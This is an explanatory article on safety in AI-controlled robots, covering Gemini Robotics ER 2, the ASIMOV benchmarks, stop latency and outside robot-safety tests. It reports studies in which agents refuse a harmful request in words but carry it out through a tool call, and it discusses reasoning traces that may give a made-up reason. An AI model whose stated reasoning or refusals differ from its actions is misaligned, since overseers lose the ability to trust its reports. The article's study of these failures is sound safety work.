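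The page's main example is a video of a child near an electrical outlet. The model identifies the risk as electric shock and calculates that the last moment to intervene is at 3.5 seconds. The example shows hazard recognition and doesn't require a robot to move. If the 3.5 seconds run from the start of the clip, a person reading four words a second would get through only 14 words of the model's reasoning before that moment, so a program that acted on the model's answer would have a better chance of intervening in time.

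Google DeepMind doesn't present written reasoning as enough by itself. On the same page, it compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and sorts them into semantic, physical and operational layers. The semantic layer covers whether an action, such as handing somebody a hot drink, makes sense in context. Parada similarly describes combining traditional physical measures with safety work on the AI.

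The protection the layers give depends on whether they fail at the same time. If a planner misses 10% of hazards and a supervisor independently misses 10%, together they miss only 1%. But a supervisor who relies on the planner's text can't react to a hand that the planner never detected, so the pair still misses about 10%. A limit on the arm's force would work even when both miss the hand.

### ASIMOV-2.0 and training a model to reason about limits

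*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's test of how well models understand physical danger. The team started from accounts of real injuries and from operating limits for robots, then used generative models to produce realistic images and videos in which a safe situation turns dangerous. A model might have to recognize that a box is too heavy to lift, or that it shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child.

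The benchmark's three parts test whether models understand the risk and severity of injuries, keep to the limits of a particular robot body, and notice danger developing in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, no major model kept its rate of constraint violations below 30% when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. At a 30% violation rate, a robot that made ten such decisions would avoid any violation only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), if the errors were independent.

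Those models date from 2025. Jindal and colleagues also trained models to do better by teaching them to reason explicitly about safety limits that a developer had put in the system instructions, which a model receives before any request. If the instructions said that an arm can lift at most 5 kilograms, for example, the model would estimate the weight of a box in its thinking trace and compare it with the limit before answering. Jindal and colleagues report the best results to date on their constraint tests and write that the traces make safety reasoning "interpretable and transparent".

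This is the best supported of Google DeepMind's claims about text, because the training targets reasoning about safety and the result is a score. But the score measures whether the model keeps to the constraints, and a model can do that even if its trace isn't an accurate account of why. It might refuse to lift a box because the box looks large, but write a plausible weight in the trace as the reason. Changing "8 kilograms" to "3 kilograms" in the trace would help test for this. If the model still refused, the written weight probably wasn't the reason.

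The distinction matters to a supervisor but much less to somebody standing under the box, who benefits from the refusal either way.

### ER 2's scores

For the current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, Hansen and Xu report large gains on two safety benchmarks. Safety Instruction Following tests whether a model keeps to physical constraints while it reasons, and Human Proximity tests whether it detects people nearby. The results are in a chart. Alicia Kirana Utomo, who writes for the customer-support software company eesel AI, transcribed these figures from Google DeepMind's published results:

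| Model | Safety instruction following | Human proximity (1 meter) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |

ER 1.6 also wrote its answers in words, but it followed safety instructions less than half the time. A developer who chose it in spring 2026 for its readable plans would have had a planner with much worse judgement than two general-purpose models. The improvement from ER 1.6 to ER 2 was in the content of the answers.

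A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. If the proximity test had 1,000 pictures, half of them with a person within a meter, ER 2's 93.0% would mean 70 mistakes. If these were all false alarms, the robot would stop too often but never miss anyone, while if they were all missed people, it would fail to detect 14% of the people within a meter.

In the model card for ER 2, Google DeepMind also reports that ER 2 complies with policies against harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it is built on. These policies cover the text a model generates, so a robot could comply with them perfectly and still knock over a pan of boiling water.

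### The stop for people

Hansen and Xu also report that ER 2 "successfully halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby" and resumes work only once the area is clear. Parada describes this as a call to a safety tool. When the planner detects a person in the camera image, it calls a stop function, which the robot's software executes.

The call would leave a readable entry in the developer's log, but nobody has to read it for the robot to stop. The protection comes from the planner noticing the person in time. That may be hard with a planner that receives at most one image per second, as the streaming version of ER 2 does. Somebody walking at 1.4 meters per second could cover 1.4 meters between two images. If the planner then took half a second to respond and the robot another 0.3 seconds to stop (both assumed), the person would have walked about 2.5 meters:

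1.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 2.52

A stop that triggers when a person is one meter away could come too late for someone walking straight towards the robot. It would work for someone who comes over and stays to watch. A robot could also have separate sensors wired directly to its brakes, which would respond much faster and wouldn't need a language model.

Parada calls a safe stop "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards", which cover robots that share a space with people. Those standards also cover how reliably the stop has to work. Engineers typically have to show that a safety-rated stop will fail dangerously less than once in a million hours of operation, and an accuracy of 93.0% on test pictures does not measure that failure rate. Google DeepMind's responsible-robotics page describes the earlier Gemini Robotics models' stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated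 system".

The model card for ER 2 tells users not to use the company's robotics models for "safety-critical applications or work", such as healthcare and transportation. This includes any other setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which, read strictly, could cover many kitchens.

It is also hard to reconcile with how the company markets the models. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini Robotics 2 calls the system ideal for guiding robots through "volatile, hazardous environments". A fire service that used it that way would probably breach the terms in the model card, which is a better guide than the product page to how far the company itself would rely on the planner.

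### ASIMOV-Agentic and the planner as gatekeeper

With Gemini Robotics 2, the company introduced a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planner can control a robot safely. Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists four abilities. In a kitchen, they might look like this:

- Refusing a task that breaks an operating limit, such as lifting a pot heavier than the arm can hold.
- Triggering a protective stop when a motor develops a fault or a person comes too close.
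- Holding back a task that the VLA is unlikely to manage, such as opening a kind of jar it has never handled.
- Asking a person for help when an instruction is ambiguous, for instance when there are two knives and the request was for "the knife".

Readable text has its most practical safety role here, because the VLA acts on instructions in words and the planner can prevent a movement by not sending the instruction. It matters most that the planner itself, or a checking program in the developer's software, can read the text. A human supervisor would mainly benefit from the fourth ability, because the system asks a person a question such as "Which knife do you mean?" and waits for an answer before the arm moves.

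The third ability is probably the hardest. Google DeepMind (2026) lists a limited ability to generalize to unfamiliar tasks among the known weaknesses of its on-device VLA, so a planner has good reason to avoid assigning it such tasks. But unless the VLA outputs some measure of confidence, the planner has to guess from the picture and the instruction whether the VLA has learned anything similar. A robot that works offline without a planner lacks this safeguard.

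Neither launch announcement gives ER 2's scores on ASIMOV-Agentic. Both refer readers to the *Gemini Robotics 2: Safety Technical Report*, and the *Evals* page describes the benchmark without giving results. The 97.9% and 93.0% scores come from the other two tests and don't measure how often ER 2 refuses an unsafe task or asks for help when it should.

All four abilities are also decisions by the planner. Once the planner has allowed the task, the VLA still chooses the knife's path to the drawer. *ARC* objects more broadly that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions and doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* proposes two further layers to fill those gaps, so its case for them depends on the gaps being real, but its point about the whole system is sound.

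In Google DeepMind's other results, the planner's score varied with who or what carried out its instructions. By Utomo's transcription, ER 2 scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating a robot by remote control, 60.0% when it directed a real VLA, and 42.9% when it directed a VLA in simulation. These scores measure task completion, not safety. The person could presumably make up for a vague instruction or recover from a bad grasp in ways the VLA couldn't. A planner's safety score likewise can't show what a given VLA will do with a sensible instruction.

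The company's researchers can look for dangerous movement directly by using a video model to predict what a robot would do in a given scene, then checking the predicted video for unsafe behavior. To test how well such predictions work, they compared them with more than 1,600 real runs by eight versions of a Gemini Robotics model on a two-armed robot. The method needs no written reasoning, so researchers could also apply it to a system like Helix.

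### Do models that write notice the danger?

A planner's text can alert a reader only to hazards that the planner has detected or at least described. Outside researchers have repeatedly tested general-purpose models on this, and the early results were poor. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarizes several of these tests. In SafeAgentBench (2024), robot planners in simulated homes were given 450 hazardous tasks and refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. AGENTSAFE (2025) scored perception, planning and execution separately, and some models that perceived the scene well still refused almost nothing.

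That second result is bad for planning but fairly hopeful for supervision. If a model writes that a toddler is sitting by the stove and then plans to carry the boiling pot past, a person or a second program could still read the warning in the text and stop the arm. The text is far less useful when the planner doesn't detect the toddler.

Newer models refuse more, at least when the request is plainly harmful. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes giving six models control of a robot and four unsafe instructions, labeled doll, burner, toaster and brick. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials, but the robot may go ahead in the rest. The other two models were GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol.

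However, a refusal of this kind is weak evidence that a readable intermediate output is useful, because the danger is in the person's request and a filter could catch it before the robot looks at the scene. *SayDo* (2026) points out that the largest group of safety benchmarks for robots and similar agents puts the hazard in the instruction.

*SayDo* follows models from chat to control of a moving robot, and it cites earlier work in which software agents refused a harmful request in text and then carried it out through a tool call. Other researchers found a similar mismatch when vision-language models point to places in a picture. A planner could therefore tell a user that it won't touch the knife while its function call contains the knife's coordinates. Both outputs are readable, but only the call moves the arm, so a monitoring program should check the calls even if the conversation is easier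 to follow.

Hazards that the request doesn't mention are harder to catch, such as a person resting a hand on the counter when the robot is asked to put a knife away. *SayDo* connects them to a long-recognized problem called negative side effects, in which an agent with a harmless goal damages something the goal left out.

In *LEASH* (November 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues introduced the RoboRisk benchmark and used it to test six recent models: three from OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. They concluded that letting such models control robots poses serious safety risks. In one of their examples, Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water. *EmbodiSafety*, from the same month, covers both understanding a risk and responding to it, two abilities that did not go together in AGENTSAFE.

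Zhu and colleagues also built three gates that work alongside the planner and share its safety policy. Developers can add them to nearly any system in which a model controls a robot. The gates apply written rules without waiting for a human reader. Sharing a policy keeps the planner and the gates consistent, but if the policy doesn't cover phones and water, all of them could allow the same accident.

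Written reasoning about safety made agents safer on IS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, but they completed fewer tasks. The benchmark has 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks, and it checks whether the agent deals with each risk at the right point in the task. For example, a robot should mop up spilled water before it plugs in a kettle. A company that markets a robot on how many chores it finishes would have a reason to leave out the safety reasoning.

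*Inspect Robots* and RoboRisk tested general-purpose models but not ER 2, so they can't confirm or contradict Google DeepMind's scores. Most benchmarks of this type also run in simulated homes. The two benchmarks do show that a recent planner that writes well may still fail to act on a hazard, which is a reason to test ER 2 independently.

### Physical Intelligence and π0.5

Black and colleagues present the written subtask as a way to improve performance, and they compare planners only by the robot's progress on chores. The later π0.7 work with the air fryer also aimed to improve performance.

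None of this is an argument for relying on the text to keep a robot safe. An outsider could make that argument, since a subtask probably lasts long enough for a person to read it and press a stop button, but the developers hadn't tested subtasks for that use. A company using the public weights would first have to add a subtask stage.

Outside researchers have measured π0.5's safety from its movements instead. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety scores to existing simulated tasks, because the usual score records only whether the robot finished in time. A robot can pass by putting the bowl on the plate even if it collides hard with something on the way. The new scores also measure how serious a violation is, whereas a pass-or-fail check with a 200-newton limit treats a 201-newton contact the same as a 500-newton impact.

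π0.5's safety rate on one group of tasks was 85.0%. The researchers then trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred example in a pair more likely relative to the other. They used the benchmark's safety labels to determine which example was preferred. The safety rate rose to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, so the unsafe share fell by almost two-fifths.

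This improvement came from judging the robot's movements and needed no written subtask. If the full model had been writing subtasks, it might have written "pick up the bowl" both before and after the extra training, and a person reading the text could not have told which version was safer. The remaining 9.2% is far too high for a robot working near people, although an unsafe run in simulation may be as minor as bumping a cabinet.

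*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tests physical safety and reasoning about safety on different models. It tests eight VLAs on whether they move safely, in scenes ranging from static clutter to situations involving people, and two other models on whether they can reason about what is dangerous. A developer who combined a planner that reasoned well about danger with a VLA that moved unsafely would have a robot that described hazards accurately but still bumped into things.

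### Figure and NVIDIA

Any safety case for Helix or GR00T N1 on its own has to rest on something other than text from the robot, such as limits built into the motors, tests of the finished robot, or compliance with an industrial standard. For a person standing close by, these may well be better grounds. A force limit applies throughout the movement, including the second or so in which a person would still be reading the text.

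Some of that evidence could come from tests the companies already run. The 183 failures in Figure's trials of Helix 2.5 include any in which a person had to step in for safety. A customer could learn more about safety from a count of those interventions, with a note of what the robot was about to do each time, than from the overall completion rate.

NVIDIA's position differs slightly because outsiders can download GR00T N1 and its updates and measure the movements they produce, as *SafeVLA-Bench* does. A manufacturer that put a planner on top of GR00T, as NVIDIA did with GR00T 2, could also test the planner's judgement much as Google DeepMind tests ER 2's. The results would apply only to that planner, not to GR00T, so a manufacturer that switched to a cheaper one would have to test again.

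Physical safeguards also have gaps. An industrial arm can usually stop by braking its joints, but a humanoid that loses power while standing may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid has to keep balancing while it stops, and in Helix 02 a learned network does the balancing. Engineers would need to test the stop in many postures and with different loads.

A force limit also offers little protection from the knife, because a blade can cut skin with far less than 200 newtons of force. The robot would need to keep the blade away from people or move it very slowly when someone is near. Engineers could check this with any of the four systems by putting a dummy hand on the counter and measuring how close the blade comes.
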